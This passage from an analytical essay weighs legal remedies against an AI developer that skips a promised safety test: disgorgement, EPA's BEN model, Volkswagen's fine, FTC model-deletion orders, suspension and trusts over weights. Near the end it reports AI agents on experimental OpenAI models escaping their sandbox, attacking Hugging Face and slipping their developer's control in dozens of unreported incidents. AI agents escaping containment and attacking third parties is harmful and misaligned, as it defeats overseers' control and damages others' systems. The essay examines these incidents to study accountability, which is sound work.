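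A reported loss is also weak evidence that a developer couldn't pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141bn and still had $131bn on hand before it sold shares to the public.

### Apportionment and proof

A court may have to separate the profit caused by the wrong from profit with other causes. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award giving two playwrights a fifth of the profits from a film that had copied their play. The film's stars and director had contributed much of the rest. The Court accepted a rough estimate because nobody could calculate the exact share.

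An AI lab could similarly argue that customers bought its model because it was good, not because the lab skipped a test. That would be a fair objection to an award of all $1,180m, but not to the $300m, because an equally good model would have gone on sale eight weeks later, so the comparison already accounts for quality. Reducing the $300m again to reward the lab's engineers would count their work twice. Musk's $134bn estimate was not based on a comparison of this kind.

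Under the Restatement, the claimant must present enough evidence for a reasonable approximation of the gain, and any remaining uncertainty counts against the wrongdoer. American copyright law requires less of the claimant, who need only prove the infringer's revenue. The infringer must then prove its costs and show which profits came from something other than the copying.

The burden of proof could decide the size of an award against the lab. If the claimant only had to prove revenue of $2.4bn, the lab would have to show that $2bn of it would have come in anyway. If the claimant had to prove the extra $400m, gaps in the lab's sales records would help the lab. In *Sripetch*, the SEC conceded that disgorgement reaches only net profits causally connected to the violation. In Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case* (2026), the defence lawyer Ashwin Ram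 advises his peers to press that point, and an AI developer's lawyers would presumably do so too.

### Interest

Suppose the lab pays three years after it made the $300m. At 8% interest a year, it owes $378m. But a fast-growing lab might have earned 25% a year by investing the money in its own business, which would turn the $300m into $586m and leave the lab with $208m after paying the award. A court could take that growth too by imposing a constructive trust over traceable assets.

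How much the lab saves on the test also depends on whether it skips the test or only delays it. If it never runs the test, it saves $20m. If it runs the test eight weeks late, it saves only the return on $20m over those weeks, or about $300,000 at 10% a year, but it still keeps nearly all the profit from releasing the model early.

### Gains that are not profits

An early release may be worth much more to a developer than the sales it brings in. Anthropic's market value briefly exceeded $2tn when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If breaking a safety commitment raised that value by 1%, the gain would be $20bn, or about 67 times the invented lab's gain.

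An award against the company would mostly miss that increase, because it belongs to the shareholders. A constructive trust would usually miss it too, since most shareholders owned their shares before the breach and did nothing wrong. But a court might order executives to hand over any new shares they received as a reward for the early launch, if they had themselves breached a duty to the claimant.

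A company gains directly from a higher share price when it sells new shares. Anthropic raised $81.34bn in its public offering, so a breach that pushed up the share price by 1% would have brought in about $800m more. A court could in principle include this in an award, but it could not treat the whole $81.34bn as profit, because the buyers received shares in return. A trust could cover the $800m only if the claimant could trace it.

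Data from early users would be easier to value. If the lab used their conversations to train its next model and would otherwise have paid $30m for similar data, a court could add $30m to the award. It is doubtful that a court would impose a trust over the data itself, because courts do not always treat information as property. Making the lab hand over a copy would also do little good if it kept its own.

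A research lead is the hardest gain to recover. The lab may learn from its first customers what to fix, then release its next model sooner too. The EPA Science Advisory Board recognised that polluters can benefit similarly from experience gained during a violation. A profit award could include the later earnings if the claimant could prove that the breach caused them, but that causal link becomes less plausible with each new model. A trust needs an identifiable asset, and an eight-week lead over a rival is not one. Courts sometimes deal with a head start by ordering the defendant to wait.

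### How the EPA prices late compliance

Since 1984, EPA has used a computer model called BEN, short for "benefit", to estimate what a polluter gained by complying late or not at all. Its staff use BEN mainly to settle cases, and if a case goes to trial, an expert makes a separate calculation. EPA's *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005) explains that the agency aims to recover at least that gain. EPA then adds a sum for the seriousness of the violation, because disgorgement alone would not leave the polluter worse off than companies that obeyed the law.

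Suppose a factory bought $10m of required pollution equipment two years late and avoided running costs of $1m a year in the meantime. At a return of 10% a year, delaying the purchase earned it $2.1m. The avoided running costs are worth another $2.1m by the end of the second year, because the first $1m has earned a year's return. The total benefit is $4.2m before BEN adjusts for tax and inflation.

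BEN assumes that the factory would have earned the same revenue if it had complied, so it requires only a few dates and cost estimates and is quick to use. The same assumption makes it unsuitable for the lab. Using BEN would put the lab's gain at roughly the $20m it saved on the test, or one-fifteenth of the true figure.

EPA knew about this gap and called the missing part "illegal competitive advantage". One of its examples was a company that starts operating before it has government approval, which is similar to releasing a model before its test. EPA asked for comments in 1996 and 1999 on how to calculate this kind of gain. Most commenters thought that no single computer model could cover such varied cases. EPA agreed and continued to assess these gains case by case.

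The EPA Science Advisory Board disliked the term and recommended two simpler categories, based on whether the violation had increased the company's sales. BEN would be enough for violations that had not. For those that had, EPA should estimate the change in profit from the facts of the case, but only if counting avoided costs alone would give a badly wrong estimate. The invented lab would clearly meet that condition.

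The board also showed that avoided costs can overstate the gain. Suppose complying with a rule would have added $10 to the cost of each item a factory makes. The factory ignores the rule and makes 100 items, but would have made only 80 if it had complied. Counting $10 for every item puts its gain at $1,000. But without the violation it would not have made the last 20 items, so its gain on those is the profit from selling them, perhaps $5 each on average. The total gain is then $800 plus $100, or $900. Singh (1993) had already complained in *EPA's Narrow Definition of Economic Benefit Vastly Increases Its Economic Benefit Estimate* that BEN's narrow approach inflated its results.

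The debate does not seem to have changed the model much. Training slides from NEWMOA, an association of waste officials in the north-eastern states, still list "wrongful profits" as something BEN does not calculate (*EcBen and BEN Model 2021*, 2022). The 2024 version of BEN on EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* page also covers only delayed and avoided spending.

BEN probably measures those costs reasonably well. Academics reviewed the method before EPA revised it in 2005, and EPA says its results are often somewhat low because the model assumes companies can write off equipment quickly for tax. But the penalties may not deter polluters. The board noticed that EPA's policy did not account for the chance of getting caught.

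It suggested ways to estimate that chance, including one that biologists use to count animals. Suppose two inspectors check the same factories independently. The first finds 40 violations, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first inspector found 12 of the second's 30, which suggests she catches about 40% of all violations. The multiplier would then be 2.5. This would be difficult for frontier AI, because there are few developers and probably too few known breaches to compare.

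The board also discussed whether a penalty should take the gain a company expected or the gain it made. If the hypothetical lab's early release lost money, a penalty based on expected gain would still take $300m, provided that was the average outcome when the lab made its decision. Most members could imagine cases where expected gain would be the better measure, but they could not agree on a general rule. A court would also need good evidence of what the lab expected, which is another reason its internal forecasts would matter.

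### Germany and the Volkswagen fine

German law includes the gain in the fine itself. Under the Act on Regulatory Offences, a fine on a company should be larger than the economic benefit it got from the offence. The statutory maximum limits only the punitive part of the fine, according to a 2015 paper by the German parliament's research service. The authorities may let the company keep some of the benefit only in exceptional cases.

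The authorities estimate the benefit by comparing the company's finances with what they would have been without the offence. The invented lab's training costs should therefore cancel out, as they do in the table above. German lawyers also count advantages other than profit, such as a stronger market position, though someone still has to estimate their monetary value.

The company can deduct what it spent to obtain the benefit, and in BGH (2022) Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this even to bribes. If a company pays a €2m bribe for a contract that earns it €10m before subtracting the bribe, its benefit is €8m. Deducting the bribe is right if the only aim is to return the company to where it started. American courts are usually less willing to let a defendant deduct money it spent on committing the wrong.

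In the best-known German case, Volkswagen also got round a test, by selling diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests but not on the road. In June 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig ordered it to pay €1bn. According to Volkswagen, €5m of that was punishment, the maximum the law allowed, and the other €995m was to take away its economic benefit. The company accepted the order and paid in full.

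The order against Volkswagen rested on a negligent failure to supervise the department that developed the engines, as *Litigation*, part of the company's 2018 annual report, explains. The prosecutors did not have to prove that management had planned the fraud. Unlike the American rule on opportunistic breach, a similar law for AI could cover a developer that was merely careless about its promised tests.

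Volkswagen did not explain how the prosecutors had calculated the €995m. The order covered 10.7 million vehicles, so the benefit comes to about €93 each. That looks more like the cost of a missing part than the profit on a car, but it doesn't establish which of the two the prosecutors were trying to measure. According to a legal opinion that the environmental group DUH commissioned a month later, the order had not exhausted the fines that the authorities could impose.

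Volkswagen's €1bn order was barely a stronger deterrent than plain disgorgement, because only €5m of it was punishment. If the other €995m was the true gain, the order would make the offence unprofitable only when the chance of having to pay was above 99.5%. A few months later, Volkswagen announced that its subsidiary Audi had received an €800m order, also with €5m of punishment. A low cap on the punitive part therefore weakens deterrence more as the gain grows.

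But Volkswagen also had to pay for lawsuits, repairs and penalties in other countries. The diesel scandal cost it €29bn between 2015 and 2018, according to Volkswagen's *Operating result*, and the €995m Braunschweig order was only about 3% of that. A carmaker tempted to do the same today would probably worry much more about the total cost than about an order of that size.

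## Taking the trained model

A developer that pays a fine or hands over its profit still has its model. A court could also target the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who holds them can copy and run. The most direct way to do this is model deletion, an order to destroy a trained model. American regulators have used it since 2019, mainly against companies that mishandled personal data.

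### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC first ordered model deletion in its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. According to the FTC, the company's Facebook app told users that it would not collect identifiable information, then did so. The company used the data to train algorithms for targeting political and commercial advertisements (Wilf-Townsend 2025, *The Deletion Remedy*). The FTC ordered it to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" the data. Cambridge Analytica had already shut down, so the order can't have hurt it much.

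Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, was still in business when the FTC issued its final order in 2021. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about face recognition, which most of them could not turn off, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had used customers' photos to train its own face recognition system. The order required the company to delete any models it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said this made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

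The FTC used similar wording in later settlements.

| Company | Wrong alleged | What had to go, besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Collecting children's information through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | Models developed from that information |
| Edmodo (2023) | Collecting schoolchildren's data without parental consent | Models developed from that data |
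| Ring (2023) | Giving staff and contractors access to videos from customers' homes while advertising its cameras as secure | Models developed from reviewing the videos, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Using face recognition unfairly to spot suspected shoplifters | Models derived from photos and videos the system had collected |
| Avast (2024) | Selling browsing data after claiming that its products blocked tracking | Models, algorithms and software based on that data |

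The FTC issued orders against two more companies, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, in January 2025. No later order of this kind is known. The FTC's complaints give little detail about the models, so it is hard to know what these companies destroyed or what it was worth.

The FTC had a practical reason to favour deletion. It used the remedy more often after the U.S. Supreme Court's *AMG* decision in 2021 took away its main route to a wrongdoer's profits. Roberts notes that the children in the WW case had probably suffered no provable economic loss, so damages would not have worked either. Wilf-Townsend thinks *AMG* does not affect deletion, because deletion restricts a company's future conduct and involves no money. But companies mostly agreed to these orders in settlements, and when Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on whether the FTC could impose one on a company that objected.

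The FTC now seems less keen to take trained models. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group over sharing users' data despite privacy promises. The order bars both companies from misrepresenting how they handle data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). In 2014, OkCupid had given about three million photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. The FTC imposed no financial penalty and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports.

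Clarifai deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them. It certified the photos' deletion to the FTC but reported the models' deletion to a congresswoman's office, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). By then it had held the photos for about twelve years, and deleting the models did not take back anything it had earned from them in that time.

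Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that, on the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that every option was still available. In December 2025, the FTC had also set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) links that decision to a White House instruction to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation. An AI developer estimating its chance of losing a model would consider both Meador's remarks and the Rytr decision.

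The case for deletion orders as a deterrent rests on theory, because no known study has measured whether they deter anyone. Rebecca Slaughter, another commissioner, wrote that companies should learn from the orders that training on illicit data was "Not worth it." Wilf-Townsend collects many similar predictions but cites no study of whether companies changed their behaviour. Such a study would be difficult, because there have been few orders and the FTC usually combined them with other sanctions.

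### Whether deletion is disgorgement

FTC officials have called the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement". Wilf-Townsend argues that it isn't disgorgement, which takes only the net profit attributable to a wrong. The FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which the whole model must be deleted if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed.

Wilf-Townsend illustrates this with Shakespeare's complete works, which come to about 1.18 million tokens (the words and fragments of words that language models process). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of the total. If OpenAI had illegally included the plays, or even a single 500-word blog post, it would have to destroy GPT-4 under the FTC's wording, although the model could write software and translate documents almost as well without that text.

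This could discourage companies from building useful models. It also gives claimants considerable leverage in settlement talks. Someone with a 5% chance of winning a deletion order against a $5bn model could demand up to $250m to drop the case, even if the developer's use of her data had cost her $100.

The usual reply is that if a company keeps the model, it keeps what it broke the law to get. Chopra argued this in 2019, when he dissented from a settlement that fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube. He wrote that the fine would not reverse the increase in value of the algorithm Google had trained on the data. Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this. A trained model remains useful after the company deletes the data, and it can help to train the next one, so fines would have to be correspondingly higher to deter as well as deleting the model does. Deleting the model also means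 the court doesn't have to put a price on the gain.

Wilf-Townsend's compromise starts with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. Deletion is fair if most of it did, but if little did, a judge should hesitate to order deletion unless the company broke the law knowingly or the model is doing continuing harm that milder measures can't prevent. The analogy is to a landowner who accidentally builds slightly over a neighbour's boundary. If demolition would be very expensive, courts usually let the building stand and may make the owner buy the strip of land.

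Some milder measures try to remove only part of what a model has learned. "Machine unlearning" adjusts the weights so the model forgets particular information, while "model editing" changes something more general, such as its ability to imitate an artist's style. Achille and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2024. They could save the cost of training a new model, but they don't yet work well. A 2024 evaluation called MUSE found that unlearning generally failed to prevent privacy leaks and could make the model worse at other tasks. Developers can also filter a model's answers, though determined users may get round the filters.

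In its copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times has requested the most ambitious deletion order so far, which would destroy every GPT model and training set that incorporates its articles. Copyright law gives this request a firmer basis than the FTC has for its deletion orders, because it expressly lets courts order the destruction of items used to make infringing copies. Roberts, who describes the case as still in discovery, thinks complete destruction is possible but would usually go too far, since a model mixes what it learned lawfully and unlawfully. She would consider partial destruction, as far as it is feasible, if the Times proves conscious wrongdoing.

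Roberts also suggests that the threat of deletion may be most useful for getting OpenAI to resume licence negotiations. Texas asked for deletion when it sued Meta over face recognition, then settled for $1.4bn without it. Meta may have paid more because of the threat, but the settlement alone cannot show how much more.

### Why a skipped test is different

In the data cases, the company broke the law and used the proceeds to build its model. The invented lab trained its model lawfully and then skipped the test. If it had run the test and the model had passed, it would have released the same weights eight weeks later. The breach produced $300m of extra profit but did not produce the model, so the argument for taking the fruits of wrongdoing does not justify destroying the weights.

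The argument would fit better if a developer had promised not to train the model, as Anthropic once did for dangerous models that lacked adequate safeguards. If a developer broke a binding promise like that, the weights would be the product of the breach.

User data can also connect a skipped test to a later model. Suppose the invented lab trains its next model on user conversations from the eight weeks of early sales. An order with the FTC's usual wording could cover that next model, even if the lab tested it properly, but not the untested model that users were talking to.

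Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) distinguishes deleting a model because of how a company built it from deleting it because of the harm it does in use. The first rests on the principle that nobody should profit from a wrong, while the second is closer to a product recall. In a review for the online journal Jotwell, Margot Kaminski explains that a recall depends on a hazardous defect and doesn't require proof of wrongdoing. Recalls range from warning labels and small repairs to refunds and a halt in production.

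A skipped test fits the recall analogy better, but it does not prove that the model is defective. Nobody knows whether the model is safe, which is a good reason to take it out of use until somebody has tested it. Deletion makes sense only if the model then fails the test and the developer can't fix the problem.

The Rite Aid case comes closest to a skipped safety test. The pharmacy chain bought face recognition systems from outside suppliers. The FTC alleged many failures, including that the company didn't test the systems' accuracy before using them. Employees stopped and searched a child after a false match. To deal with the careless use, the FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. It used deletion to deal with the data, ordering Rite Aid to delete models derived from the images it had collected, which were not necessarily the models that had made the mistakes.

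### The arithmetic for a $5bn model

Suppose the invented lab's model is worth $5bn to it. That is more than the $1.18bn profit from selling it, because the lab also uses the model in its research and to help train successors. If deletion is the only sanction, the lab's expected loss is p × $5bn, where p is the chance that a court orders deletion and the lab complies. This loss exceeds the $300m gain when p is above 6%.

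The lab expects a 20% chance of losing a case over the breach. If judges always ordered deletion, skipping the test would carry an expected loss of $1bn, so the lab would run it. But a judge may well refuse to destroy a $5bn model over the $300m the lab gained by skipping the test. If judges ordered deletion in only a quarter of the cases the lab lost, the chance of deletion would fall to 5% and the expected loss to $250m, and skipping the test would be profitable again.

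| What happens if the lab loses the case | Expected cost | Expected payoff from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Disgorgement every time | $60m | $240m |
| Deletion every time | $1bn | −$700m |
| Deletion a quarter of the time, otherwise nothing | $250m | $50m |
| Disgorgement every time, plus deletion a quarter of the time | $310m | −$10m |

Deletion can therefore still help even if judges rarely order it, as long as they take the profit in every case. In the last row, neither remedy would be enough alone.

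The $5bn figure applies only if the court acts before the model loses value. Suppose its value halves every six months as better models replace it. After 18 months it is worth $625m, and the threat of deletion deters only if p is above 48%. After three years it is worth about $78m, so even certain deletion would leave the lab with a large net gain. A developer could therefore expect to make deletion nearly harmless by prolonging the lawsuit.

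The lab might also train the model again. A company that loses its unlawful data can't lawfully repeat what it did, but the invented lab still has lawful data and code. Retraining would cost $500m. If it took twelve weeks, the lab would also lose $35m a week in profit on sales, or $420m. Deletion would then cost it $920m instead of $5bn, and the threshold would rise from 6% to about 33%. To prevent this, the court would have to forbid retraining for a time, and most of the deterrence would then come from that ban rather than from the deletion.

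Destroying the model also wastes whatever good it could have done, and nobody receives the $5bn. If the model is the lab's main asset, deletion could leave the lab unable to pay people it has harmed. Wilf-Townsend notes that a private claimant could avoid the waste by selling the developer the right to keep its model. A public agency might not think it legitimate to accept money for letting a company keep benefiting from a violation.

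### Suspending the model

The simplest alternative is for the court to order the lab to stop serving the model until it has run the promised test. The court would decide in advance what result would allow the lab to start again, and would appoint an outside evaluator to run or check the test.

Suppose this happens once sales have levelled off at $50m a week. Over eight weeks the lab loses $400m in revenue but saves $120m in serving costs. It must also pay $20m for the test. The net cost is $300m, exactly what it gained from the breach, and nobody has to calculate that gain from the lab's accounts.

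Suspension therefore has the same weakness as disgorgement. At 20% enforcement, it costs the lab only $60m on average. The lab loses a further $84m if a tenth of its customers never come back and the model would have stayed on sale for another 24 weeks.

If the model fails the test and the lab can't fix it, the suspension becomes permanent. This costs the lab much more, but the lab would still have the profit from its earlier sales, which would be about $368m if the court stepped in after 20 weeks. The court would therefore have to order disgorgement as well.

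The order should also cover the lab's own use of the model. Otherwise the lab could stop selling it but keep using it to speed up research. Suspending an untested model achieves very little if a newer one has already replaced it.

### Making the lab wait

A head-start injunction can work even after the original model is obsolete. Courts use it mainly in trade secret cases. A company that steals a rival's design may reach the market a year earlier than it could have honestly. If the secret later becomes public, a permanent ban would be excessive, so the court may bar the company from selling for about as long as the theft saved it. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most American states have adopted, lets an injunction continue long enough to remove the commercial advantage.

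For the invented lab, the court would establish that the breach saved eight weeks, then make the lab hold back its next model for eight weeks after it was ready. Existing customers would keep the current one. If the next model sells as well as this one, the delay costs the lab $280m. If it sells twice as well, the delay costs $560m, which would deter the breach if the chance of enforcement were above about 54%. A short delay can therefore become a stronger deterrent in a fast-growing industry.

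A court would struggle to decide when the next model is ready, because the lab controls most of the evidence. The lab could start the eight-week wait early by declaring an unfinished model ready, then finish the model during the wait. The court could prevent this by starting the wait only when an outside evaluator confirmed that the lab had completed its safety tests.

A judge could also lengthen the delay to make up for weak enforcement. At $35m a week and a 20% chance of enforcement, the lab would have to wait about 43 weeks. That would punish the lab rather than just remove its head start, so it would need a different legal basis. In the United States, a private claimant would also have to meet the usual test for a permanent injunction, which considers whether money would be an adequate remedy, the hardship to each side and the public interest.

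### A trust over the revenue

A court could instead let the lab keep selling the model but give the proceeds to someone else. The constructive trust over Snepp's royalties worked this way. The lab would pay the model's revenue, less the costs the court allowed, into a separate account, and a trustee would distribute it.

If the trust covered only the $300m gain, it would take the same amount as disgorgement but also protect the beneficiary from the lab's other creditors. If it covered the model's entire $1.18bn profit, it would deter the breach whenever the chance of enforcement was above about 25%. But the lab would have earned $880m of that profit anyway.

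The beneficiary of the trust would normally be whoever had a right to the test, such as a customer whose contract promised one. If the lab had made its promise to the public, there would be no obvious beneficiary, but a statute or settlement could name a charitable fund that pays for independent safety testing and let the state attorney general enforce the trust. The fund would earn more the longer the model stayed on sale, so it should have no say in whether an untested model keeps running.

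### Transferring the weights to a trustee

The most drastic alternative to deletion is to transfer the model itself. The court would appoint a trustee, and the lab would give the trustee the weights and the software needed to run them, then delete or lock its own copies. The trustee would have the model tested. If it passed, the trustee could license it to the lab or another company and pay the income to the beneficiary.

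Permanently transferring the model could cost the lab as much as deleting it, up to $5bn, but the model would still exist and could still be useful. The lab might pay a large sum to license it back. Transferring the model only until the test was complete would be a more enforceable form of suspension.

A claimant would find it hard to get a court to order a lab to transfer its model weights permanently for skipping a test. The lab created the weights lawfully before the breach, so the claimant would struggle to show that they belonged to anyone else in equity. The court might also doubt that weights are property at all. The claimant would have a much stronger case if the lab had contracted to deposit the weights with a trustee whenever it released a model untested.

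Someone would also have to keep the weights safe. As Wilf-Townsend explains, anyone who obtains them can largely reproduce the model's abilities without paying to train it. A trustee's duty is to the beneficiary, who may want as much income as possible, but good security mainly protects everybody else. So it would be better to split the work. A professional trustee could decide who gets a licence, an outside evaluator could test the model, and a custodian with highly secure computers could hold the weights.

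The order should make the custodian responsible for preventing theft and unauthorised use, and require it to carry insurance, although no policy might be large enough to cover the theft of a dangerous model. Moving the weights also creates another copy to protect. It may be safer to leave them encrypted in the lab's data centre and divide the access keys between the lab and the custodian, so that neither could run the model alone. The lab would then remain responsible for the building and the machines.

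For each remedy, the table shows how much it would cost the invented lab if enforcement were certain, and how likely enforcement would have to be to deter the breach.

| Remedy | Cost to the lab | Enforcement probability needed | Does the untested model stop running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | $5bn, or $920m if the lab can retrain | Above 6%, or 33% | Yes, unless copies survive |
| Suspension until the test is done | $300m | None is enough unless customers leave | Yes, until it passes |
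| Eight-week delay to the next model | $280m, or $560m if sales double | None is enough, or above 54% | No |
| Trust over the $300m gain | $300m | None is enough | No |
| Trust over the whole profit | $1.18bn | Above 25% | No |
| Permanent transfer of the weights | Up to $5bn | Above 6% at that cost | Only if the trustee stops it |

### Copies and successors

It is very hard to prove that a lab has deleted a model. Copies may be on thousands of servers, in backups and with cloud companies, and a single hidden drive could hold another. A certificate like Clarifai's is useful mainly because a company that lies in one risks further penalties. A court could also appoint a monitor to inspect storage records, get confirmation from the cloud companies and interview the engineers who had access.

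It is easier to check whether a lab is still selling a model than whether it has kept a copy. Before deletion, the monitor could record the model's answers to a set of secret questions, then ask the lab's later products the same questions. Matching answers, particularly matching mistakes, would suggest that the lab had reused the old model, though models trained on similar data can also make similar mistakes. This check would miss a copy that the lab used only for its own research.

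Deleting the model can also destroy evidence, since someone who later sues over harm it caused may need to examine it. The court could have a custodian keep a sealed copy, but the custodian would then have to protect the weights for years.

Developers often train a new model to imitate an older one's answers, which is called distillation. If a deletion order covered only the original weights, the developer could distil the model into a successor before the case reached court. If distillation cost $200m and preserved nearly all of the model's value, deletion would cost the developer only about $200m, less than it gained from the breach.

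A court could extend the order to successor models, as the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording does for models built from unlawful data. If the successors were worth another $20bn, the expected loss would exceed the $300m gain whenever p was above 1.2%. But a judge would probably be even more reluctant to destroy $25bn of models, especially if the newer ones had passed their own safety tests. No order can delete what the lab's engineers learned from building the first model, either. Making the lab wait before its next release deals with that advantage better than destroying files.

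Deletion hardly works once a developer has published its weights. Court orders generally don't bind people who weren't part of the case. Wilf-Townsend points out that an order for Meta to delete its LLaMA model would therefore not reach the millions of copies that other people hold. The FTC made Rite Aid ask anyone who had received its images to delete them and any models derived from them, but Lee notes that it is unclear what would happen if a recipient refused. A deletion order might therefore punish a developer that kept its weights private much more than one that had released an untested model to everyone.

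### Customers who depend on the model

Taking away a widely used model also hurts people who did nothing wrong. A business that has built its software around the model may have to switch suppliers and test everything again. A hospital might have nothing suitable to switch to. Kaminski reports Lee's concern that deletion can seriously damage companies elsewhere in the supply chain while having little effect on the one responsible.

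A court could reduce the harm by giving customers notice, letting them return to the lab's previous model and making the lab pay for the move. It could also exempt some essential uses, if an outside evaluator thought they were safe enough. But a long notice period lets the lab keep earning money from the untested model, and the court may have to shut down a dangerous model immediately.

Wilf-Townsend would have judges weigh these effects on third parties before ordering deletion, which makes the threat less credible against the most popular models. Suppose the invented lab would face a 10% chance of losing its $5bn model if few people relied on it, but only a 5% chance if thousands of businesses did. Widespread adoption of the untested model would then cut the expected loss from $500m to $250m and make the breach profitable.

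## How a lab in a race would respond

The invented lab faces enforcement only if somebody discovers the skipped test. Its 20% chance of enforcement could, for example, be the product of a 50% chance of discovery, a 50% chance of proof once the skipped test is discovered, and an 80% chance of payment once the breach is proved. Raising the chance of discovery to 75% would raise the chance of enforcement to 30% and reduce the lab's expected payoff under disgorgement from $240m to $210m.

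### How a skipped test comes to light

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the Hugging Face platform for about two and a half days. The attack came to light because Hugging Face noticed it. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had already seen models escaping their sandbox (an isolated test environment) in late May and let the evaluation run.

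When a lab skips a test, there is no victim to report it unless the model later causes harm. Without a victim, an employee has to report it or an outsider has to obtain the lab's records.

Two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the attack to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Emails like these could help a claimant prove that a breach was deliberate, but the public heard about them only in late September.

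Outside evaluators can find problems too, but they usually depend on the developer for access. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in August. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though he considered talking to METR part of his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

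Incident reports cover only what a company chooses or has to disclose. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). But California's law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), and Constantin adds that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed. Even a law that required labs to report every incident would often fail to reveal a skipped test, because a lab that skips a test and has no accident has no incident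 to report.

Officials can subpoena the test records themselves, but they have to suspect something first. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and California's sent one on 30 September. California complains that it received little more than "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office.

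The Hugging Face case is therefore weak evidence of how often skipped tests are discovered. It involved an outside victim, a public attack and several investigations, and OpenAI still disputes what it did wrong.

### What an employee risks by speaking

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing put nearly $2m of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to show how little the law protected him. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and breaking a voluntary safety commitment may not be illegal.

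SB 53 goes further, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that it protects warnings about danger only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1bn in damage. Late amendments also narrowed which employees it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An employee who reports that a lab broke the framework it published under SB 53 is probably better protected, because breaking the framework violates the law. The employee would have less protection if the lab had made the promise only in its fuller voluntary policy.

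A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect employees of AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one broke the law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Their amendment would also cover contractors.

Someone who could lose $2m may not report a violation even if they are protected from dismissal. In larger cases, the SEC pays people who report securities violations 10% to 30% of the money it collects. A similar reward from the invented lab's $300m would be $30m to $90m. Disgorgement and whistleblower rewards could therefore support each other, although some people would report for the money rather than to protect the public.

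### Slow courts and short leads

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, just under four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices challenged in the suit. This is the closest known attempt to use disgorgement against an AI developer over its safety promises, though the claims are for misleading the public and creating a public nuisance, not for breaking a safety framework as such. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had found.

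California filed four months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for a government lawsuit, but an eight-week lead that began on the day of the disclosure would have ended two months before the filing. Judgment takes much longer. The highest courts ruled ten years after George Blake published his book, nine years after Nebraska last took too much water and eight years after the SEC sued Charles Kokesh. Cases that get that far are unusually slow. Volkswagen accepted its €1bn order without contesting it, less than three years after the diesel scandal broke.

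A judgment three years after an AI model's release would probably concern a model that few people still used, because AI models go out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI released its first model with a High cybersecurity rating in February 2026, and by September it had announced one rated Critical.

Interest makes up for the lab's use of the money, but during those three years the lab may also have hired better researchers, tied customers to its software and raised money for a larger training run. Its rival, which ran the promised test, cannot get those eight weeks back and usually has no claim to the award.

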